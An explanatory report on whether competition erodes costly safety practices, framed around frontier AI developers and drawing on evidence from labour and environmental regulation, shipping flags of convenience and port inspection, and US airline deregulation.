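# Does competition erode costly safety practices? Evidence from ten industry cases and frontier AI

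## The question and what would count as evidence

In a race to the bottom, rivals each lower a costly standard because the others have done so, or because they expect the others to. Most writing on the subject is about governments, which may relax labour law or pollution control, or cut taxes, to attract business. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) traces the reasoning to the French financier Jacques Necker in 1788. The same reasoning applies, with little change, to firms and safety. Maintenance, testing and training take money and time, so a firm that does them can lose business to one that does not.

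Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have applied the same argument to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international panel of experts warned that competition can discourage these companies from spending on safety. The panel acknowledged that direct studies of such spending were lacking, and relied on economic theory and on other industries, including early commercial aviation. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, drug makers compete hard on time to market and still rarely race to the bottom on safety. An anonymous expert in the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead expects AI firms to release dangerous products, as car and chemical companies did. Both may be right about their own examples, in which case the useful question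 is what makes the industries differ.

### Two claims about competition and safety

This report tests the claim that competition reduces safety when safety is costly and rivals can skip it. Competitive pressure is how much business a firm loses if its price is higher, its product later or its quality lower than a rival's. As that loss grows, every safety measure costs the firm more, because it loses sales in addition to paying for the measure.

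In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, describe how a race can erode safety when coming first brings the largest reward. One company moves money from safety testing to faster development. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to do the same. At the end, they hold roughly the places they would have held anyway, but all of them sell a riskier product. Each would have preferred that everyone stay careful. They add that latecomers to a market sometimes do better than pioneers, and that firms have less reason to race where being first brings little.

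In the laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed their opponent were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also reacted to the opponent's earlier choices. This is some evidence that people respond to a race in the way the theory requires, at least in a game, though a real company also has to consider customers, insurers and lawyers.

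The opposing claim is that those outsiders punish unsafe firms, so competition can raise safety. Buyers who know which product is safer will pay more for it or switch to a rival that offers it. Courts award damages, insurers can charge careless firms more, and a scandal reduces repeat sales. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) recounts a 1978 case in which the United States Supreme Court took a similar view. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. The Court refused to consider safety as a defence and held that competition ultimately brings better goods as well as lower prices. The legal scholars Posner and Easterbrook argued in 1981 that only a lack of information could lead to improperly low quality, and that lawsuits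 and direct safety regulation were adequate to deal with it.

It is less clear how well lawsuits do that job. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews research with mixed findings: heavier liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, and competition sometimes makes products less safe.

### What buyers cannot see, and who gets hurt

Hidden quality is a property of a product that buyers cannot check before they buy, such as whether a restaurant kitchen washed the chopping board. Third-party harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price does not reflect it. For example, a driver who puts off replacing worn brakes endangers the cyclist in front. In an everyday race to the bottom, one food courier starts riding through red lights to deliver sooner, and before long the others do the same. This case involves both hidden quality and third-party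 harm, because customers cannot see how the couriers ride and the pedestrians they endanger did not order the food.

Buyers can learn about hidden quality by waiting for failures, but as Askell and colleagues point out, this leaves the public exposed and doesn't help if a failure is irreversible. Even perfect information would not solve the problem of harm to third parties, because the people harmed are not the ones buying the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms also have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

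Competing firms' incentives change when a harm is large enough to hit them too. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms face a common risk of disaster. They race perpetually if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

Reputation ought to solve the problem of hidden quality, and economists have worked out what it costs. A firm that cheats saves money once and then loses its customers for good. A firm that stays honest earns its margin again and again. For honesty to pay, there has to be a margin, so the price must lie above the cost of making the good product. Kranton gives the lowest price at which no firm gains by cheating:

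p* = c_H + ((1 − δ) / δ) × (s_max / s_mean) × (c_H − c_L)

Here c_H and c_L are the costs of a good and a bad unit, and δ is the value today of one pound earned next period. The ratio s_max / s_mean compares the largest share of customers the firm might get in one period with its average share, because the firm gains most from cheating when its share is unusually large. Suppose a good unit costs £10 and a bad one £8, the firm values next year's pound at 90 pence, and its share is steady. It then needs a price of about £10.22 if buyers find out within a year. If they take ten years, it needs about £13.74, because it can keep the saving for a decade before any customers leave.

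Kranton adds that price competition can destroy the margin. Suppose every firm charges p* and one cuts its price for a single period. If the new customers will stay, buyers can work out that the firm will still keep quality up, because it will have more future sales to profit from. So they switch. Every rival can do the same, so p* cannot hold, and firms lose the profit that made honesty worthwhile. If a price cut wins customers only briefly, buyers have no reason to believe the firm will keep quality up, so nobody switches and reputation works. The model favors reputation in one respect, because all buyers learn at the end of each period exactly who cheated. *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) reaches a related result by a different route, in which a firm gains less from protecting its reputation when products become closer substitutes.

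### Four changes that people confuse

"More competition" can mean that new rivals enter a market or that existing firms gain the freedom to set their own prices. People often group these with the financial distress of a single firm (losses, heavy debt or lack of cash) and the privatization or outsourcing of work that the state or a firm used to do itself. All four can strain safety budgets, but for different reasons.

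If the state fixes the price, a new rival can win customers only by offering something better. Ricard Gil, an economist at Queen's University in Canada, says in Smith School of Business' *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies* that competition seems to raise quality where regulators firmly control prices, but that the evidence is unclear where they do not. Financial distress can occur without any rival. A recession or a badly financed takeover can cause it, and a monopolist short of cash may skip maintenance while a rich firm in a crowded market does not. Privatization can transfer a monopoly to a new owner without adding competitors. Outsourcing changes who does the work and who knows the condition of the equipment, even if the number of competitors stays the same.

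The short list of studies that Kranton cites shows how easily different kinds of evidence can be confused. One found that advertising lowered both the price and the quality of optometrists' services, which is evidence about price competition. Another found that quality suffered when some British health services were put out to competitive tender. A third linked US airlines' profits to their safety. Each is useful, but none can substitute for the others. Economic deregulation removes state control over prices, routes and entry, though safety rules may stay in force. It makes the kinds of evidence harder to separate because it usually introduces new rivals and free pricing together, and may also bankrupt some of the old firms.

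### How researchers look for an effect

The simplest test compares the accident rate (accidents divided by exposure, such as departures, miles or ship-years) before and after a reform. Its weakness is that other things also change the rate over the same period, above all technical progress. If an industry's accident rate was falling by 5 per cent a year before a reform and falls by 3 per cent a year after it, the rate will be 26 per cent lower after ten years, and the reform can look like a success. But the rate will also be 23 per cent higher than if the old trend had continued, and nobody knows whether it would have.

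Researchers who study regulation have had the same difficulty with regulatory chill, in which competition stops standards from rising without making them fall. Esty and Geradin thought it impossible to prove, since the evidence would be improvements that never happened. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest looking for indirect evidence. If countries improve their standards when their competitors do, then competitors' inaction probably explains some of the cases in which nothing improved.

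A panel study compares many firms with each other and with themselves over many years. This lets the researcher control for permanent differences between firms and for events that affected the whole industry in a given year. It does not establish whether financial losses cause accidents, because weak management can cause both, and an accident can cause losses by frightening customers away.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a reform exposed to competition with the change in a less exposed group. Suppose accidents per million miles fall from 10 to 8 among firms that face new rivals, and from 10 to 6 among firms that do not. Both groups improved, but the rate fell by 2 less among the exposed firms. Attributing that difference to the reform requires assuming that both rates would have changed by the same amount without it. If a government deregulates a whole industry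 at once, there may be no unexposed group for comparison.

All three methods work poorly when accidents are rare. An airline with half a million flights a year and a risk of one fatal crash per million flights should expect a crash every two years. If cost-cutting doubles the risk, it should expect one every year, but about 37 per cent of years will have none. A year without a crash is therefore very weak evidence that the risk hasn't risen. Researchers instead count things that happen more often, such as minor incidents, failed inspections and overdue repairs. Those counts depend on who reports them, and a firm that reports honestly can look less safe than one that does not.

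Accident inquiries get closer to the mechanism than any statistical study, because investigators read internal memos, question managers and trace the path from a budget cut to a missed repair. But inquiries are held only after accidents, so they leave out firms that cut the same corners without an accident and firms that faced the same rival and kept their standards. Even a long list of famous cases cannot show how often pressure leads to cuts, because people remember those cases for ending in disaster. Hindsight also distorts how people read the evidence, since every email about saving money looks like a warning once people have died.

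### The dispute over labour and environmental standards

Researchers have tested the race to the bottom most directly among governments competing for investment, which differs from firms competing for customers, and they disagree. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) followed 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that each country's labour rights moved with the average elsewhere, with larger economies given more weight. A decline of one standard deviation elsewhere went with a decline of 3.8 per cent at home. The effect was mainly in how governments enforced the law and much less in the law itself.

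Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi object that a statistic of this kind is the same whether countries' standards fall together or rise together. They counted only deteriorations among a country's close competitors, and judged closeness by what each country exports and how much of it. They found no race to the bottom in nearly three decades of data. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since the first concerns competition for foreign investment and theirs concerns competition in exports. Im and McLaren (2021) likewise find little evidence that globalization moves labour rights in either direction. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed work on labour, the environment, corporate law and banking, and concluded that a race requires both firms that move across borders because of regulation and governments that write their rules to influence those moves. They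 found both conditions together only in rare circumstances.

Konisky's results on pollution have changed between studies. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) examined how American states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. According to the abstract reprinted by Good Authority, the states reacted to one another, but not in the way a race to the bottom predicts, with states responding to a rival's laxity but not to its strictness. Konisky and Woods did find that pattern in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, which used 35 years of data on air pollution and surface mining. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, also found that economic competition between states helped spread laws that forbid state agencies to set pollution limits stricter than the federal minimum. Much of the erosion these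 studies find is in enforcement, which is a reason to look at inspections as well as statutes.

### Six questions to ask of any industry

Because the general claim is so unsettled, we have to rely more on the details of each market. The answers to six questions give an idea of whether competition is likely to weaken or strengthen safety practices.

1. Can buyers see safety? If they can, a careful firm can charge for its care. A trustworthy published score may serve as well as the buyer's own eyes.

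2. Who bears the harm? A passenger who distrusts an airline can fly with another. People who live under the flight path have no such choice, and the airline does not need their custom.

3. Do rivals compete on price, quality or speed? A price war squeezes the money for safety and a race to be first squeezes the time for testing. Competition on quality can pull safety up, provided buyers count safety as part of quality.

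4. Can the firm afford safety? A firm close to bankruptcy saves the money today and may not exist when the claims arrive. Even a healthy firm cannot pay out more than it has, and Askell and colleagues note that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes for that reason.

5. Is there a safety floor, enforced by someone the firm cannot choose? A safety floor is a minimum that every competitor must meet by law or as a condition of access to the market. It stops a rival from winning business by going lower. A paid checker, meaning an inspector, rater or auditor whom the firm itself picks and pays, has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one can lose the client.

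6. How soon and how surely does someone detect and punish cutting? A manager who expects an inspector next month has a reason to do the repair. One who expects the consequences in fifteen years may have retired by then.

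## Shipping and flags of convenience

In international shipping, firms can choose which country regulates them. Every ship must fly the flag of some country, and that country's law on safety, labour and pollution applies on board. A Greek shipowner would once have flown the Greek flag almost automatically. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) explains that the same owner can now register a ship in Liberia, even if the ship has no Liberian crew or lenders and will never visit a Liberian port. International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but lawyers disagree about what that means.

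An open registry is one that accepts foreign shipowners. Critics call many of these registries flags of convenience, and most researchers use the list kept by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global union body that has campaigned against such flags since 1948. By Vuillemey's count, the flags on the ITF list had 30.4 per cent of the world fleet's carrying capacity in 1980 and 55.1 per cent in 2019. The combined share of container shipping under these flags and 15 other open registries rose from 19.6 to 82.3 per cent.

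### How an owner chooses a flag

In *Evolution of the deep-sea fleet that supports Canada's international trade*, O'Keefe compares choosing a ship's flag to choosing where to incorporate a company. A flag with low taxes and few crew rules saves the owner money every year. It can also cost the owner money, because insurers may charge more, some charterers (the firms that hire ships) avoid certain flags, and port inspectors and unions may delay ships that fly them.

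The flag state is supposed to adopt the international safety conventions, then check and certify that its ships comply. The conventions set minimum standards, but each country decides how many to sign. Butt, Johnson and colleagues note in *15 Years of Shipping Accidents* that the states which sign very few attract the owners most concerned with cutting costs.

A registry earns a fee from every ship, while every inspection costs it money. If it turns a bad ship away, a rival can take the fee. O'Keefe found registries offering zero tax and discounted fees, and one state that registered ships over the internet without seeing them. Some governments have hired private firms to run their registries, and American companies manage those of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization notes that some registries are profit-making businesses that can change owners, and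 that their administrative costs fall as more ships join. Nik Winchester of the Seafarers International Research Centre at Cardiff University argued in 2003 that registries in this market put profit ahead of effective regulation. Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states* reports that the US Federal Maritime Commission has expressed a similar concern and announced an investigation into countries that may compete for fees by spending little on inspection.

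The older maritime countries reacted much as the theory predicts. As ships left for open registries, Norway, Denmark, France and the United Kingdom opened second registers that taxed owners less and gave them more freedom in how they ran their ships. But a country can relax its tax and crewing rules without relaxing its safety rules. Norway's second register, for example, refuses ships over a certain age.

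Many flag states leave surveys to classification societies, private organisations that check a ship's hull and machinery against technical rules. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it, much as bond issuers pay credit rating agencies. Knapp (2007), in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, lists a change of society, or a society's withdrawal from a ship, among the facts that would help inspectors find substandard ships. Societies vary enough in quality that port inspectors keep a list of flags that delegate surveys to underperforming ones. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, gives a good mark to flags that stay off that list in its *Flag State Table 2018* (2018).

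### Casualty rates by flag

Alderton and Winchester (2002), in *Flag states and safety*, tested whether ships under flags of convenience have more accidents. They used 3,194 casualties (recorded accidents of any severity) among cargo ships from 1997 to 1999. For each flag, they calculated annual casualties per 100 ships in its non-fishing fleet and averaged the rates over the three years. They included all 179 flag states, 58 of which had no casualties.

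Flags of convenience had a worse record than national flags and second registers. The rate for second registers did not differ statistically from the others, which Alderton and Winchester attributed to the small size of that group. They found large differences among flags of convenience and concluded that the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to be inferior. These newer flags advertised that they had few rules, while the older ones seemed to be tightening theirs.

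A second source is useful because the ITF sponsored a related audit of flag states by the same two researchers. O'Keefe used total losses (ships that sank or were beyond repair) from 1985 to 1999. Flags of convenience lost ships at twice the rate of 15 traditional maritime nations, and tonnage at three times the rate. The table gives the rates for all seven flags of convenience with usable data, and for some other flags with poor records. A figure of 2 means twice the average rate of the traditional nations.

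| Flag | Ships lost | Tonnage lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags of convenience** | | |
| Liberia | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Bahamas | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Panama | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Cyprus | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Honduras | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| St Vincent | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| Malta | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| **Other flags** | | |
| Greece | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Spain | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Turkey | 2.2 | 5.9 |

Turkey's national flag did about as badly as Panama's and much worse than Liberia's, measured by ships lost. The figures also complicate Alderton and Winchester's conclusion about newer registries. Alderton and Winchester classed all seven of these flags of convenience as old, so the difference between old and new registries cannot explain most of the variation in the table. O'Keefe's data do not list the newer registries separately, so we cannot use them to determine whether those were worse still.

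These ratios do not adjust for the age or type of ship. O'Keefe cites research by Bergantino and Marlow, which found that British owners tended to move their older and larger ships to foreign flags. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the ships rather than the registries, although accepting a worn-out ship is also a registry's decision about safety. Early loss counts are also unreliable. Lloyd's Register initially reported 179 ships lost worldwide in 1996 and later raised the figure to 255.

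Shipping as a whole became safer while flags of convenience spread. The world fleet lost 4.0 ships per thousand in 1985 and 2.3 per thousand in 1999, a fall of 43 per cent. Over the same period, flags of convenience grew from 13 to 22 per cent of all ships. If their ships had sunk at twice the rate of others throughout, that shift alone would have raised the world loss rate by about 8 per cent. Better technology and regulation could easily have offset an increase of that size, so the overall decline does not show that the flags were harmless.

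### One ship, one company

Owners can also limit what they would have to pay after an accident by registering each ship to a separate company. Vuillemey examined the 29,691 active ships above 10,000 gross tons (a measure of a ship's internal volume) in September 2020 and found that 89.97 per cent of the companies registered as owners had only one ship. If a tanker pollutes a coastline, its victims can claim against a company whose only large asset may have sunk, while the parent group keeps its other ships.

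Groups could have innocent reasons for this structure, such as making ships easier to sell. To separate the motives, Vuillemey followed 1,715 large ships that ended their working lives between 2000 and 2019. Within the same group in the same month, ships that were larger, older or had only a single hull were more likely to belong to a separate subsidiary. These are the ships most likely to cause an expensive accident. In the three months after port inspectors detained a ship for serious defects, it also became more likely to change its registered owner, an effect nearly twice as large as that on changes of the ultimate owner. Some groups apparently responded to a detention by moving the ship to another of their own companies.

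Old ships are also a liability because they are full of toxic waste. Most end up on beaches in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers take them apart by hand and several die each year. To avoid being linked to this, the original owner usually sells the ship to a middleman, who changes its flag for the final trip. Vuillemey defines a last-voyage flag as one adopted in the last three months of a ship's life. Almost no ships used one in the early 2000s, but 55.2 per cent of those scrapped in 2019 did. Palau, with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants and under 0.001 per cent of the world fleet, supplied 59.5 per cent of these flags that year.

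Vuillemey argues that competition drives the move to flags of convenience in a race to the bottom. He tested this with the Baltic Dry Index, a measure of the price of carrying cargo. Ships were more likely to switch to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low, and the result was statistically significant in three of his four tests.

Low freight rates hurt every shipowner at once. To study financial distress that hits one owner alone, Vuillemey looked at groups that had just lost a ship at sea, which is expensive and happens more or less at random. In the next three months, these groups were more likely to move their other ships to flags on the ITF's list. This evidence is weaker, because the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level and disappears under the wider definition of a flag of convenience.

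Both tests measure whether ships changed flag, but not whether they then had more accidents. Casualty rates vary widely among these flags, so a switch to Liberia may imply a quite different accident risk from a switch to Honduras. Butt and colleagues suggest that cost pressure leads to accidents more directly, through small crews and short port stops that exhaust sailors, but they do not estimate how many casualties this causes.

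### Inspection in port

In March 1978 the tanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. It flew the Liberian flag and belonged to a major American oil company. The spill damaged the coast of France, a third party that had played no part in registering the ship. The accident gave coastal countries a reason to inspect ships that others had already certified.

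Several European countries had just agreed to check working conditions on foreign ships in their ports. After the wreck, governments wanted an agreement that also covered safety and pollution, and 14 of them signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding in 1982. This kind of inspection is called port state control. Each member promises to inspect a share of the foreign ships that call at its ports, share the results with the other members, and detain any ship that falls far below the standard. Other regions later made similar agreements.

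Port inspections reduced the advantage of registering under a lax flag. An owner could still register a ship anywhere, but to trade with Europe the ship had to meet the European port's standard. The port's inspectors earned no registration fees, and the owner could find more lenient ones only by sending the ship elsewhere. A detained ship earns nothing while it waits, and inspectors at other ports may learn of the detention and examine the ship more closely.

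The Paris group also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags based on inspection results, and uses them when deciding which ships to inspect. A black-listed flag brings extra inspections and delay, so owners of sound ships have a reason to avoid it, and a registry that wants those owners has to improve its record.

Private customers added their own checks. Since 1993 oil companies have shared inspection reports on the tankers they hire, so an owner can lose several customers over one bad report. The companies check partly because they may have to pay for a spill from a ship they don't own. After the tanker Erika broke in two off France in 1999, French judges held Total, the oil company that had chartered it, responsible along with the ship's operator.

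Knapp assembled 183,000 port inspections and about 11,000 casualties to test whether inspections make ships safer. Inspectors choose ships that look dangerous, so inspected ships may have more accidents than others, and a simple comparison would mislead. She found that inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of very serious casualties, the class that includes total losses and deaths, but found no measurable effect for serious or less serious casualties. This might be because inspectors are better at finding a rotten hull than at preventing a minor collision, but minor accidents are also harder to count.

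Her results suggest which ships inspectors should visit. Flag is only one of many variables that help to predict a substandard ship, along with age, type, size, classification society and past defects. Data on recent changes of owner and oil companies' inspections would improve the choice further. She also found that a ship's chance of detention depended heavily on the port it visited and how inspectors there treated defects. The minimum safety standard was therefore higher in some ports than in others, and the owner of a poor ship could choose routes that avoided the stricter ports.

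Canada's figures show how hard it is to judge inspections by what inspectors find. The accident rate of foreign ships in Canadian waters fell by 51 per cent between 1991 and 2000, but inspection results showed no similar improvement. For six years, about half of the ships inspectors boarded had defects and 11 per cent were bad enough to detain. O'Keefe suggests that inspectors kept finding bad ships because they were getting better at choosing which ships to board. New rules after major oil spills, including the American requirement for tankers to have double hulls, may also have contributed to the fall in accidents.

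### Did open registries become as good as national ones?

Defenders of open registries say the old criticism is out of date. *From flags of convenience to flags of deceit* (2025), an article on the law of ship nationality, reports that more than 70 per cent of the fleet uses open registries and that concerns about whether they can control foreign-owned ships have largely subsided. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper that supports owners' freedom to choose a flag, blames the abuses on a group of shoddier registries.

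There is good evidence that an open registry can be safe. Liberia already matched the traditional maritime nations in ships lost between 1985 and 1999, though it lost more tonnage because its ships were larger. Butt and colleagues reviewed accidents from 1997 to 2011 and found that the ITF's list of flags of convenience did not match the flags that performed badly. In 2011 that list even included the second registers of France and Germany. The ITF defines a flag of convenience by where the owner lives, which need not affect how well the ship is maintained.

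But good registries do not stop bad owners from registering elsewhere. Vuillemey tracked how many international conventions each flag state had signed and found that each time ships changed flags, they moved to states that had signed fewer. The largest drop came with the last change. A registry that raises its standards may therefore improve its own record by losing its worst ships to a competitor, without any improvement in the ships.

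Signing a convention is also weak evidence that a flag state enforces it. Lloyd's List names Tanzania, Cameroon, Comoros, Palau, and St Kitts and Nevis as the flags with the worst records for owners abandoning crews without pay or supplies. Four of the five have signed the convention that requires financial security for abandoned sailors. As with the labour standards in the previous section, the main weakness is enforcement.

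So the reply holds for the large, established registries, whose customers need access to closely inspected ports, but not for open registration in general. Butt and colleagues found that accidents were associated with a group of the worst-performing flags, as well as with old ships and general cargo ships. Part of the reason may be that general cargo ships do not usually face the private inspections that oil companies demand of tankers, though age probably matters as well.

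### Tankers that evade sanctions

The most serious problem in the mid-2020s is the "dark fleet", or shadow fleet, of tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions on countries such as Russia and Iran. Port inspections and customers' checks do little to restrain these ships. Lloyd's List counts a tanker as part of the fleet if it is at least 15 years old, works only in sanctioned oil trades, hides who owns it and uses deceptive practices. Many of these ships change flag repeatedly. Some fly the flag of a country that never registered them, so no government is responsible for their condition.

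In May 2023 the tanker Pablo exploded off Malaysia, killing three of its crew. It flew the flag of Gabon, which Baird Maritime's *Escape and evasion* describes as a favourite of operators seeking to evade sanctions. One accident cannot establish an accident rate, but the Pablo illustrates how the usual checks fail. Buyers of sanctioned oil need a ship that will carry it and are unlikely to reject one over its maintenance. Major oil companies do not hire these ships, which often have doubtful insurance. The ships can also pass close to a coast without entering a port where a strict inspector might board them.

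Competition between owners is only part of the explanation, because sanctions create a demand for secrecy that ordinary shipping does not have. Competition between registries still matters, because a tanker that loses one flag can find another country willing to register it for a fee. Lloyd's List says there are legal obstacles to banning such ships from ports in peacetime. It suggests stepping up port inspections until they amount to harassment, which would work only on ships that come into port.

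## American airlines after deregulation in 1978

Unlike shipowners, who can choose which country regulates a ship, American airlines have one safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 left the FAA's rules in force, so airlines still had to meet federal standards for pilot training, maintenance and flight operations. The Act ended the economic controls of another federal body, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated fares, routes and the entry of new airlines. These controls had suppressed price competition, so airlines competed on service instead. The government phased them out between 1978 and 1983, which allowed airlines to set their own prices, drop unprofitable routes and enter their rivals' routes.

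The minimum safety standards therefore stayed in the law, but the FAA struggled to enforce them. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reports that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985 while the FAA's staff shrank. The number of inspectors per airline fell from four to 1.5 over the same period. The FAA later admitted that its inspectors spent so much time certifying new airlines that they left most routine inspections undone. From 1984, a series of audits led to large fines for well-known airlines. Eastern Airlines received a record fine of $9.5 million, though it claimed that many of its violations were trivial paperwork. *Aviation Safety* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA still could not compare airlines' compliance because its inspectors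 followed no standard procedure.

### The accident record

Flying became safer in the decade after deregulation, although critics had expected it to become more dangerous. Barnett and Higgins (1989) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of this and other early research, Rose (1991) found that total accidents per flight were 54 per cent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

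The rate might have fallen even faster without the reform. To check, Rose extended the trend from 1955–77. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to it, although they were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990. Savage, who had data up to 1996, extended the trend from 1960–78 and got a less reassuring result. Accidents per flight had levelled off around 1980 and ended up well above the trend. Deaths per passenger-mile kept to their earlier trend until a run of five very deadly crashes in 1994–96. The death rate could keep falling while accidents per flight did not partly because the average journey had grown 20 per cent longer. Most of the risk is in take-off and landing, so a longer flight has less risk per mile.

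Savage attributes the levelling-off to technology. Jets and better air traffic control had brought most of the earlier gains, and in 1996 Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the mainstay of the domestic fleet. He thinks it is a stretch to blame deregulation for the lack of new technology. He is probably right, but deregulation affected all the airlines, so there is no comparison group to settle the question.

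The causes of accidents are more informative than the total number, because if airlines had saved money on maintenance, more planes should have crashed from equipment failure. Oster and Zorn (1989) sorted accidents at the established jet airlines by the event that started each one. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 per cent, more than the total did. Accidents due to pilot error fell by at least as much as the total.

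Kennet (1990) looked at maintenance directly, using the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between maintenance shop visits but were no more likely to shut down. Airlines may therefore have cut visits that had done little for safety. But with only 42 engines, Kennet could easily have missed a small increase in shutdowns.

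### New airlines

Barnett and Higgins also found that flying on new airlines was much riskier. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death per flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 jet airlines that had entered the market since 1978. These figures imply that the new airlines made about 5 per cent of the flights and accounted for about 40 per cent of the risk.

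This result depends on three fatal crashes, one each at three of the 19 new airlines. The other 16 had no passenger deaths. If crashes occur at random, three crashes are consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the lowest figure, the new airlines' risk would be nearly three times that of the established airlines, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is very uncertain.

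Studies that counted all accidents, including the many nonfatal ones, mostly found no difference between new and established airlines. Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones and found that the new airlines did no worse on accidents or FAA inspections. They also found weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. Evans (1989) estimated that new airlines had roughly half the accident rate of established ones, other things equal, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely. Oster and Zorn found no significant difference on five of six measures. On the sixth, fatal accidents, the newer group had 0.90 per million flights, compared with 0.22 for the established group.

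Some of the disagreement is about which airlines count as new. World Airways had flown charters for years before deregulation let it sell scheduled interstate flights. Its two accidents amounted to 51 per million flights. Most studies group it with People Express, which was a new company.

Inexperience may explain why new airlines did worse only on fatal accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, measured experience by the miles an airline had flown. An extra billion miles was associated with about 22 per cent fewer fatal accidents, but she found no clear effect on total accidents. Oster and Zorn's count of accidents caused by pilot error fits this explanation, since newer airlines had 0.60 per million flights and the old national carriers had 0.16.

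A new generation of airlines had entered the market by the 1990s, and their safety record was worse. Savage found that new jet airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 flights in 1991–95, compared with 5.1 for established ones, although their pilots deviated from air traffic control instructions less often. The new airlines made so few flights that Savage estimated their higher rate caused only 1.3 extra deaths a year.

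### Profits and accidents

If competition harms safety by leaving airlines less money to spend on it, airlines should have more accidents after less profitable years. Rose tested this with a panel study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin to reduce the chance that the accidents had caused the low margins.

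The airlines in her panel averaged 1.3 accidents a year, and only one fatal accident every six years. Ordinary regression suits such small counts badly, so Rose used a Poisson model, which is designed for rare events that happen independently of one another:

expected accidents = flights × exp(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors include average flight length, experience, the share of international flights and whether the airline flew in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. A separate term for each year accounts for new technology.

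Rose estimated b at −0.97, which means that a margin 5 percentage points higher went with about 5 per cent fewer accidents the next year. For fatal accidents the reduction was more than 15 per cent, but less precisely estimated. If an airline's margin falls from +5 per cent to −5 per cent, which is two steps of 5 points, its expected accidents are multiplied by 1/0.95², a rise of about 11 per cent. Its expected fatal accidents are multiplied by at least 1/0.85², a rise of at least 38 per cent.

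These increases start from a very low level. The airlines in the panel had 3.4 accidents per million flights in 1981–86. An airline with 225,000 flights a year would therefore have about one extra accident every 12 years if it lost money at that rate throughout. Neither a passenger nor an inspector who looked only at accidents could notice such a change.

The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This weakens the objection that bad managers cause both losses and accidents, although a change of management could still harm both profits and safety.

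Savage objects that about three-quarters of the data come from before deregulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, richer airlines could buy the safer second generation of jets sooner, and that alone might have produced the link. When Rose split the data into ten-year periods before and after 1978, the estimate stayed negative in both, but there were too few accidents for the results to be conclusive.

Rose says that the result is not an argument for or against deregulation. It concerns financial distress, and she did not estimate how much deregulation reduced profits.

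### Why smaller airlines reacted more

Rose divided her airlines by size and also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that don't cause serious injury or damage and are far more common than accidents. Her incident data cover 26 of the airlines from 1981 to 1986. The table uses her estimates to show the change associated with a margin 5 percentage points higher, comparing each airline with itself over time.

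| Size | Flights a year | Airlines in accident data | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | 15 | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Medium | 75,000–225,000 | 14 | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Large | Over 225,000 | 6 | 3% fewer (not significant) | 4% more |

The accident data are too sparse to prove that an airline's size matters, but the incident data are clearly inconsistent with all airlines reacting to financial trouble in the same way. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so if those in trouble hide some, the link between financial trouble and incidents at smaller airlines is even stronger than the table suggests.

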